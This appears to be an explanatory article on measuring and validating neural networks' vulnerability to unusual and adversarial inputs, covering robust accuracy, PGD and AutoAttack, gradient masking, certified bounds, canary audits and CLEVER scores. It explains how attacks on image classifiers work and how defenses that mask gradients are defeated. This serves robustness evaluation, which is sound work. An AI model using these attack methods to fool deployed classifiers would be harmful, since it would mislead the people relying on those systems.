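# Measures of neural network vulnerability to unusual and adversarial inputs, and how they are validated

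## What a measure of vulnerability estimates

A measure of vulnerability estimates how readily a neural network makes mistakes on inputs that differ from its training data or that someone has altered to mislead it. Test accuracy does not estimate this, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and are unaltered. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani and colleagues (2016) examined a network that correctly classified 91.31% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For 61.5% of the test images, they found a change of at most 20 levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, that altered the network's answer. The average change for those images was under 3 levels.

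### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

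Suppose a network looks at a photograph of a cat and produces logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Softmax converts these to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.84 means an 84% chance of being right. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the others, here 3 − 1 = 2. It is negative when the network misclassifies the image.

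The loss is a single number for how bad an output is, given the correct answer. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy is 0.17 here, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

A gradient lists how fast such an output or loss changes as each of many quantities changes. These quantities are the pixels for the input gradient and the network's weights for the parameter gradient. Training uses the parameter gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who cannot change the weights can use the input gradient to change each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Researchers also use both kinds of gradient to compute anomaly scores, which measure how unusual an input is for a given model.

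An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or unwanted output. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph "automobile", and then "truck" after a change of at most 3 levels per pixel. A person would not classify the picture differently after a change that small.

Other troublesome inputs involve no attacker. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that is given a picture of an airplane. Neither label is correct, but the classifier may still assign one confidently if the airplane happens to share features that separate cats from dogs. The classes can also stay the same while conditions change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli,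 2025) gives the examples of fog, blurred cameras, and a vision model trained on daytime images that is used at night. In these cases a correct answer exists, and the network may well give it.

The airplane and the night scenes are both out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different source than the training data. The difference between the sources is called a distribution shift. One can also count adversarial inputs as OOD, as *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) does, though it notes that snow does not adapt to defeat a classifier. Because attackers do adapt, the kind of number one can rely on is different for adversarial inputs.

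### One input, one model, one deployment

People use the word "vulnerability" for at least three objects, and a number that describes one of them can be useless for another.

The natural measure of vulnerability for a single input is the minimal adversarial distance, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. A common definition of size, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. Another, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance over all pixels together. A distance under one definition is a poor guide to the distance under the other, so readers need to know which definition a reported distance uses.

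A model's vulnerability is how often or how easily it fails under a stated threat, such as "any change of up to 20 levels per pixel". Bastani and colleagues propose two measures. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs for which some change within the limit makes the model fail. Adversarial severity is the average size of the smallest such change for those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. Their CIFAR-10 network had a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 levels, while a network for handwritten digits had 7.15% and 12.4. The first network is worse on both measures, but the two need not agree, since a model might fail on very few inputs but need only a tiny change to fail on each. The more common summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly when changes up to a fixed size are allowed.

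All of these are averages or shares, so they don't show the weakest cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. To find such samples, they gave a false label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing images that a reference model placed close to another class. They then trained a network with a standard defense and looked for small changes to these images that would bring back the true label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the images for which the network had learned the false label, while an ordinary attack with the same limit on the size of the change succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because they chose borderline images and pushed them toward their true class, but the objection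 to averages doesn't depend on the gap.

The number of failures in a deployment depends on the users as much as on the network. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small regions and weight the failure rate in each by the probability that the next input falls there. The weights form the operational profile, a software engineering term for how people will use a program. Suppose a network misreads 0.1% of road signs by day and 4% at night. In a fleet that encounters 5% of its signs at night, the probability of misreading a sign is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. In a fleet that encounters half its signs at night, the probability is about 2%, even though the network and all its minimal adversarial distances are the same.

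The accuracy a classifier needs also depends on how many inputs it handles. The least demanding failure rate in the aviation standards Lohn surveys is one failure in a thousand hours. He calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more often than that.

A language model samples its words at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore begins with the elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled response to a fixed query shows a given unwanted behavior. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a test of a thousand queries will find no failures 99.9%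 of the time, but ten million queries in use will almost certainly produce at least one. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day.

A classifier can even score perfectly at one level and badly at another. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog". No alteration to an image changes its label, so the classifier is perfectly robust by a definition that requires only stable answers, even though it is useless.

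### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Researchers usually cannot compute the minimal adversarial distance exactly for a network of practical size. Instead, they rely on upper bounds, lower bounds, and estimates that are not known to be either.

An attack searches for a change that fools the network. If it finds one of size 5, then 5 is an upper bound on the minimal distance, since a smaller change might also work. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a good result may therefore come from a strong defense or from a weak attack, and that the usual evaluation cannot separate the two. Bastani and colleagues got very different results from two search methods on the same digit classifier with the same limit of 20 levels. The older method gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, and their own gave 7.15%.

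A proof can give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. A verifier calculates what values the logits could take if every pixel varied within some limit, and checks that the correct class always scores highest. If it does, that limit is a certified radius, and no attack can succeed inside it. Some methods give this guarantee only with a stated probability. Exact verification is NP-hard and can take exponential time in the worst case, so practical methods often compute looser ranges for the logits and may certify a radius much smaller than the true one.

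*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy for two CIFAR-10 networks, allowing changes of up to 2 levels per pixel. One network withstood a strong attack on 68.39% of images, and a verifier proved it safe on 65.08% of images, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The other withstood the attack on 72.41%, but the verifier could not reach a result for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and the paper lists its certified share as roughly zero. The second network may still be the more robust of the two, but nobody has shown that it is.

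Only a lower bound on the smallest change that works can support a security claim, which is that no change below a certain size will work. Attackers will test this claim, and they have every reason to search harder than the evaluator did. An estimate can be above or below the true value, even when its designers intended it as a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made this objection to the CLEVER score, writing that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER estimates a lower bound from sampled gradients, and its estimate can be too large.

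The two kinds of claim also differ in what refutes them. As Jung and Szyller observe, one counterexample inside a certified radius refutes the certificate, whereas a robust accuracy of 90% already allows for failures, so a single new one does not refute it. A good estimate may be enough when the concern is fog or nightfall, because no attacker is searching for the worst case.

### What validation requires

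How would anyone know that an estimate is good? Somebody has to compare it with failures that actually happened, and that takes some care.

The comparison requires a definition of failure. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that much of the research on OOD detection has the stated aim of catching a classifier's errors, but tests whether a score can tell one dataset from another. For example, if a classifier is trained to distinguish apes from bears, such a test counts an ape of a breed absent from the training data as an outlier even if the network classifies it correctly, and counts a misclassified bear from the ordinary test set as normal. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the aim is to catch errors, scores should be judged by how well they detect the classifier's own errors.

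Validation also requires an outcome recorded independently of the score. Bastani and colleagues trained their digit classifier further on adversarial inputs from the older search method. Adversarial frequency then fell by a quarter when measured with that same method, from 1.32% to 0.99%, but barely fell when measured with the other method, from 7.15% to 6.97%. Checking a gradient-based score only against a gradient-based attack carries a similar risk, because uninformative gradients can make the network look robust on both.

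Simple baselines can be hard to beat, both in the laboratory and outside it. When Jaeger and colleagues compared scores from several separate research fields, the best overall was the largest softmax probability, which requires no extra computation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) could not show that its forecasts of a new model's misbehavior were better overall than assuming no change from its predecessor.

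Finally, the comparison requires a statistic. For example, five photographs might each have a vulnerability score computed in advance. Testers add artificial fog to each photograph in steps from 1 to 10 and record the level at which the classifier first misclassifies it. Level 4 is the fog expected on the road.

| Photograph | Score | Fog level at first error | Wrong at level 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
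| A | 0.9 | 2 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | 6 | no |
| C | 0.6 | 3 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | 8 | no |
| E | 0.1 | 7 | no |

AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positive cases are A and C, the errors at level 4. Pairing each with the negative cases, B, D and E, gives six pairs. The error has the higher score in every pair except C against B, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would give 1.

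Rank correlation uses the whole fog column. From most to least vulnerable, the scores rank the photographs A, B, C, D, E, and the fog test ranks them A, C, B, E, D. Spearman's version adds the squared differences between each photograph's two ranks, 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and gives 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Kendall's version compares pairs of photographs. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order in both lists and two are not, so the result is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Both versions range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. The swap of D and E lowers both correlations but does not change the AUROC, because the classifier gets both photographs right at level 4.

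These statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by a hundred leaves them unchanged. An AUROC of 0.83 is compatible with a model that errs on 1% of its inputs or on 40%, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the failure rate in deployment. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that some scoring methods alter the classifier itself, and that a method that makes the classifier worse may raise AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

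Five photographs are also far too few, because random scores would reach an AUROC of 0.83 or better one time in five, and a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or better one time in fifteen.

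## Measuring vulnerability by attacking the model

The most direct way to measure a network's vulnerability is to search for the smallest input change that fools it. Most published robustness figures come from such searches, and a poor search makes a network look more robust than it is.

### From single distances to a curve

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to an input x, y the correct class, and δ a change added to the input. The minimal adversarial distance is

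D(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

where x + δ must still be a valid image and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2, evaluators sometimes use ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and ℓ0, the number of pixel values that change at all. An image that the network already misclassifies has a distance of zero.

For a budget ε, the largest size of change allowed, robust accuracy is

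ρ(ε) = (number of test images with D(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images)

Plotting ρ against ε gives the robustness-perturbation curve. It starts at the network's ordinary accuracy, never rises as ε grows, and eventually reaches zero. The area under the curve equals the average minimal distance, because each image adds to the curve's height only up to its own minimal distance. For example, an image with a minimal distance of 5 adds its share from ε = 0 to ε = 5 and nothing beyond that.

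Suppose five images have minimal distances of 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11 levels per pixel for model A, and 5, 6, 7, 7 and 12 for model B.

| Budget (levels) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 11 | 0% | 20% |

Which model is more robust depends on which sizes of change matter. An evaluator who tests only changes of 4 levels will find B far more robust, and one who tests only changes of 8 levels will find the opposite. At 11 levels B is ahead again. The average distances are 7 for A and 7.4 for B, so the area under the curve slightly favors B.

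### How an attack searches

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes that the attacker can read the network's weights and therefore compute the input gradient of the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

new image = P(current image + η × sign of the input gradient)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, depending on which direction raises the loss, and η is the step size. The projection P moves any pixel value that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 120 goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and then stays there if the gradient remains positive. Each step updates all the pixel values at once, and the attacker then computes a new gradient. The attack succeeds if the network's answer becomes wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version that needs less computation because it takes a single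 step equal to the full budget.

PGD tests whether it can make the model misclassify each image within one perturbation budget. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. One common design tightens the limit on the change after each success, loosens it after each failure, and reports the smallest change that worked. A single run therefore gives a distance for every image, and these distances are enough to plot accuracy against budget.

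A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that causes an error, and a failed attack does not show that the network is robust. The gradient describes the slope of the loss only at the current image, so the search can stop at a local peak where the network still classifies the image correctly, even if a change in another direction would have caused an error. The measured curve of accuracy against perturbation size therefore lies on or above the true one. If the evaluator keeps the best result for each image, more steps, new starting points and additional attacks can lower the curve but not raise it.

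### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A stronger attack can lower a model's measured robustness by a surprising amount. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of the failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to two choices that researchers rarely examined, the step size and the loss. Their improved version doesn't need tuning for each new defense. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

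AutoAttack is a test that combines four attacks. Two are forms of the improved PGD, one with a cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss based on a ratio of logits. The third, FAB, tries to minimize the size of the change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The results below are for four published CIFAR-10 defenses, labeled P to S, at a budget of about 8 levels. Each figure is the percentage of test images the network still classified correctly.

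| Defense | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Q | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| R | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| S | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The attacks give roughly the same result for P. For R, FAB failed on every image, but the four attacks together did better than the best of them alone because they succeeded on different images. S looks like an excellent defense under one attack, but two others show that it has no robustness at this budget. Croce and Hein ran the same test on 49 deterministic networks. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage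 points.

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls the leaderboard the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. The leaderboard ranks networks at fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It also shows results from outside attacks that do better than AutoAttack, though the difference was a few hundredths of a percentage point for the top CIFAR-10 entries in the paper.

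Croce and colleagues exclude networks from RobustBench if their input gradients are generally zero, if they have random components, or if they run an optimization procedure on each input before classifying it. Such designs often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the network much more robust, and no standard test measures their robustness reliably.

### When gradients mislead the attack

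All three exclusions concern gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not help to find adversarial inputs that exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes masking geometrically. An effective defense moves the boundary between classes further from the image, whereas masking leaves the boundary in place and turns the gradient so that it no longer points toward it. An attack that follows the gradient then finds only large adversarial changes or none at all, so the measured distances and robust accuracy are too high.

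The scale of the logits alone can cause masking. The earlier photograph of a cat has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change the prediction for this image or any altered version of it, so no minimal distance changes. But it brings the softmax probability of "cat" so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

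Croce and Hein found this fault in defense Q. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. AutoAttack's logit-ratio loss avoids the problem. Its basic form is minus the logit margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat this is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67, and multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change it.

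*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same fault in networks that read voting ballots, and traces their zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. These networks have only two classes, so they have no third-highest logit for the ratio to use. A modified version of the loss avoided the problem.

Other defenses mask gradients because of how they are built, often without their inventors intending it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. When a defense included a processing step with no useful gradient, they ran that step normally and replaced it with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For defenses that altered the image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient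 over many random draws. With such techniques they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits on the attacker set in the original papers.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs: a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack; an attack without gradients does better than one with them; random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed; raising the limit on how much the input can change does not raise the success rate; and the success rate stays below 100% even with no limit.

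The effect was extreme in one of Gomes's networks, which was trained on adversarial inputs from the one-step attack at a budget of 16 levels. It classified 71% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy rose to 77% under the one-step attack at a budget of 8 levels and to 88.5% at 16 levels, but fell to 0% under PGD at both budgets.

However, passing these checks does not show that a network is free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had come to treat the list as sufficient, although it does not cover every case. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with a gradient-free attack and finds masking in one type of model. PGD was the stronger attack on the other models, which the paper takes as confirmation that they have no masking. This conclusion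 is too strong, because both attacks may have missed the same adversarial inputs.

The problem also affects newer and well-known defenses. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes 2025 research that found masking under some settings in TRADES, a well-established training method. Other 2025 work found that defenses that use an image generator to clean each input fail once the attacker computes the gradients correctly.

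### The attack frontier

An evaluator who has run several attacks would like to know how much a better one might still find. *AttackBench*, a 2024 benchmark of gradient-based attacks, offers a partial answer, and Scionis and colleagues extend it. They run a pool of attacks on a network and keep the smallest successful change for each image. The curve that results is the attack frontier. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks single attacks by how close they come to this curve, with a score that Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index:

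AOI = (R − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (R − area under the frontier)

Here R is the network's ordinary accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas stop at that budget. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1.

Suppose one attack on model A finds distances of 3, 5, 9, 10 and 11, and another finds 4, 3, 9, 10 and 11. The frontier takes the smaller value for each image, which gives 3, 3, 9, 10 and 11, with an average of 7.2. It reaches zero at 11, so R is 11. The first attack has an average of 7.6 and scores (11 − 7.6)/(11 − 7.2), or 0.89. The second has an average of 7.4 and scores 0.95. Together they score 1. But suppose the true distance for the first image is 2, which neither attack found. Measured against the true distances, the pair would score 0.95.

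A high score therefore means an attack comes close to the best result in its pool, but the whole pool may be weak. This matters particularly for Scionis and colleagues, because all the attacks in their pool use gradients. They acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defenses that mask gradients. If masking weakened every attack in the pool equally, each one could score close to 1 while the measured curve was far too high. AutoAttack at least includes one attack that masking would not affect.

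Scionis and colleagues used the index to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing among attacks. They measured computing in queries, each of which is one forward pass through the network to compute an output or one backward pass to compute a gradient. Their procedure starts with no queries and repeatedly adds whichever ones raise the average index most per query. They ran it on 17 defended networks to choose combinations of attacks, then tested these combinations on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each.

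The table compares the results with AutoAttack's on those 13 networks. The last two columns give the number of networks on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, first by AOI and then by robust accuracy at the usual single budget.

| Size of change | Mean AOI, AutoAttack | Mean AOI, 4,000 queries | Mean AOI, 12,000 queries | At least as good by AOI | At least as good at one budget |
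|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The gain is clearest for ℓ2, where the new combinations lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by 1.5 percentage points on average. Even the 4,000-query version did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks, although AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries. For ℓ∞, the most studied case, AutoAttack was slightly better at its own budget, by 0.2 points on average. The AOI comparison is a little rough because AutoAttack does not produce a full curve. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines, so differences of a few tenths of a point may mean little. There is no AutoAttack comparison for ℓ0.

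### Ranking defenses without choosing a budget

Models A and B are invented, but the rankings of real defenses also depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets. For ℓ2 changes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses changed rank by at least five places somewhere in the range. For ℓ∞ changes, all ten ImageNet defenses changed rank by at least two places. Some movement is inevitable, because at very small budgets the ranking is close to a ranking by ordinary accuracy. But Scionis and colleagues also found pairs of defenses that swap places above the usual budget, which this doesn't explain.

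To fix this, they propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI). For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved, and these distances form the defense frontier. A network's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. If the five distances for A and B refer to the same images in the same order, the frontier is 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12, which averages 8.4. A scores 7/8.4, or 0.83, and B scores 7.4/8.4, or 0.88.

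B scores higher on the index, although A withstands a change of 8 levels on three times as many images. The index avoids choosing one budget by weighting all budgets equally, but equal weighting is also a choice. It also extends the comparison to the point where no network in the group classifies any image correctly. RobustBench keeps its budgets small enough that the correct label should not change, whereas the largest changes on a full curve may make a person hesitate over the label too. The frontier depends on which networks are compared, so adding a strong new one can lower the other networks' scores.

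The DOI still requires choosing how to measure the size of a change, which affects how networks rank. One CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes ranked first of 20 for ℓ∞ but sixteenth for ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 changes, ranked first for ℓ1 but sixteenth for ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues suggest using the curves to save computation. They reject a new defense if an attack that needs little computation already puts its curve below the curve an established defense has after an attack that needs a lot, since further attacks could only lower the new defense's curve. This is a sensible screening rule, but it doesn't prove that the new defense is worse. The established defense's curve is also an upper bound, and an attack from outside the pool might lower it further.

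### What a canary audit measures

Jung and Szyller look for a network's weakest images by giving some of its training images false labels and testing how easily a small change brings back the true labels. They call the relabeled images canaries.

To choose the canaries, they train a reference network on the original data and compute a score for each training image:

score = m − ε × (sum of the absolute entries of the gradient of m)

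Here m is the logit margin over the runner-up, the highest-scoring wrong class. The second term estimates how far m could fall if every pixel value moved by ε in the worst direction and the gradient stayed the same. With m = 2, ε = 8 levels and gradient entries that add up to 0.3 per level, the score is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. A negative score suggests that changing each pixel value by at most ε could switch the prediction to the runner-up.

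The 500 images with the lowest scores, 1% of the training set, were relabeled with the runner-up class and served as canaries. The defense was adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial inputs generated during training. The network learned the false label for 337 of the 500 canaries (67.40%). For each of those 337, a 20-step PGD attack searched for a change of at most 8 levels that would restore the true label. The successful changes averaged 3.87 levels.

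Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit exposes failures that standard evaluation largely misses. But the recovery rate of 91.10% and the ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% measure different weaknesses. The attack success rate measures how often an attack makes a correct answer wrong, while the recovery rate measures how often a false answer that the experimenters planted becomes right.

Their control experiment helps separate these effects. For each canary, they picked an unaltered training image of the same class with a similar score and left its label alone. The network still misclassified 119 of these 500 images as the runner-up class.

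| Images | Answer before the attack | Answer that counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images classified correctly | Correct | Wrong | 36.82% |
| Canaries with a learned false label | Planted false label | Correct | 91.10% |
| Matched images, never relabeled | The network's own error | Correct | 99.16% |
| Random images with random false labels | Planted false label | Correct | 80.00% |

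The matched images recovered even more often than the canaries, and with smaller changes, 2.82 levels on average. So an image does not need a planted false label to be easy to recover. Jung and Szyller accept this and say that relabeling makes the vulnerable state appear more often. Choosing borderline images may not be essential either, since random ones recovered 80% of the time, although the network had learned only 15 of their false labels. All three high rates are for changing a wrong answer to the right one. The table has no row for borderline images that the network classifies correctly and an attack then turns wrong, so it does not show how much weaker than average those images are.

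Jung and Szyller also point out that the audit separates defenses that look alike on standard measures. With 1% canaries, adversarial training and two of its variants, MART and TRADES, had attack success rates between 35% and 39%, but recovery rates of 91.10%, 88.59% and 64.29%. This gap could reflect a difference in robustness or in how firmly each network learned the false labels, because the networks with lower recovery rates had learned more of those labels (67.40%, 80.60% and 98.00%, respectively). Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. When they put ten copies of each canary into the training data instead of one, the network learned more of the false labels, and the recovery rate fell from 65.60% to 35.88%.

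The audit produced no counterexample to a proof. For two defenses that come with a certified radius, no true label returned within that radius.

An evaluator can also find the weakest cases with a minimum-norm attack, which already gives a distance for each image. Sorting model A's images by distance puts those at 2 and 3 levels first, while its robust accuracy is 60% at both 4 and 8 levels. The attack requires no false labels or retraining, and it finds the same kind of failures that robust accuracy measures.

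## Estimating robustness without running an attack

A minimum-norm attack computes many gradients for each image, but a single gradient is enough for a rough estimate of the minimal adversarial distance. Several methods are meant to improve on that estimate, replace it with a proof, or avoid gradients.

### The logit margin divided by the gradient

Let m(x) be the logit margin and g its input gradient, with one entry per pixel value. For a small change δ,

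m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The prediction becomes wrong when the margin falls below zero, so an attacker needs the smallest δ that lowers this sum by m(x). By Hölder's inequality, a change of size s can lower it by at most s times the dual norm of g, and some change of that size achieves this. The estimate is therefore

distance ≈ m(x) ÷ (dual norm of g)

The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the change to the input. It is the gradient's Euclidean length for ℓ2, the sum of the absolute values of its entries for ℓ∞, and the largest of those absolute values for ℓ1.

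Suppose an image has two pixels, a margin of 2 and a gradient of (3, 4). The gradient's length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the ℓ2 estimate is 2/5, or 0.40. Lowering the pixels by 0.24 and 0.32 is a change of that size, and it reduces the margin by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. For ℓ∞, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to 7, so the estimate is 2/7, or about 0.29, and both pixels fall by that amount. Jung and Szyller chose their canaries using a score that is a rearrangement of this ℓ∞ estimate.

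With more than two classes, the runner-up is not always the nearest class. If a third class trails by 3 but the gradient of that gap has length 10, the prediction switches to the third class after a change of 0.30, a smaller change than the runner-up requires. A careful estimate divides the gap by the length of its gradient for every wrong class and keeps the smallest result.

For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the estimate is exact, provided the changed pixels stay within their valid range. For a curved model, the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose the margin at distance t along some line is 2 − t − t². The slope at the image is −1, so the estimate is 2, but the margin reaches zero at t = 1. If the margin is instead 2 − 3t + t², the estimate is 0.67 and the true distance is again 1. We can't tell from the gradient at the image alone whether the estimate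 is too high or too low. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. These networks are piecewise linear, so the estimate is exact only if the nearest error lies in the same linear piece as the image.

### How CLEVER works

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score, which uses the steepest gradient near the image instead of the gradient at the image. The local Lipschitz constant L is the largest dual norm of the margin's gradient within a distance R of the image. A change of size s within that region can lower the margin by at most L × s, so no change there smaller than m(x)/L can cause an error. If the gradient in the two-pixel example reaches a length of 8 somewhere in the region, the bound is 2/8 = 0.25, below the 0.40 estimated from the gradient at the image.

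This would be a proof if anyone knew L. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) gives a way to calculate it, but also shows that even a good approximation is hard to compute in general. CLEVER estimates L from samples, as follows:

1. Pick a wrong class and take the predicted class's margin over it.
2. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, compute the gradient of the margin at each, and keep the largest dual norm.
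3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the margin by the end point, and cap the result at the ball's radius.

For a score that covers all wrong classes, one repeats the procedure for each and takes the smallest result.

The fourth step is needed because the largest gradient in a sample is usually smaller than the largest in the ball. Under extreme value theory, the suitably rescaled maxima of large batches can converge to only three families of distribution, of which the reverse Weibull suits a quantity with a finite maximum. Weng and colleagues tested this fit, and it passed on at least 93% of images for every network. But the test compares the fitted distribution only with sampled gradients, so it can't detect a steep region where no samples were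 taken.

Such a region could easily be close to the image. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The ball's radius was 5, with pixel values scaled to a range of 1, so nearly all the ℓ2 samples were about 5 units from the image. Attacks on the ImageNet networks needed changes of less than 1 unit on average.

The procedure is also slow for something meant to replace an attack. One batch took 5.0 seconds on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, so 500 batches take about 42 minutes for each pairing of an image with a wrong class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

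### The 2018 comparison with attack distances

Weng and colleagues compared the score with two attacks on 11 networks. The stronger ℓ2 attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong class. The table gives their ℓ2 results for three ImageNet networks, using 100 test images and a random wrong class as the target.

| Network | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance |
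|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the CLEVER score matches the attacks well, and the averages have the right order of magnitude. But the scores and the attack distances rank the three networks in opposite orders. The attack distances are close together, so the reversal may mean little, but these results give no evidence that CLEVER can rank networks.

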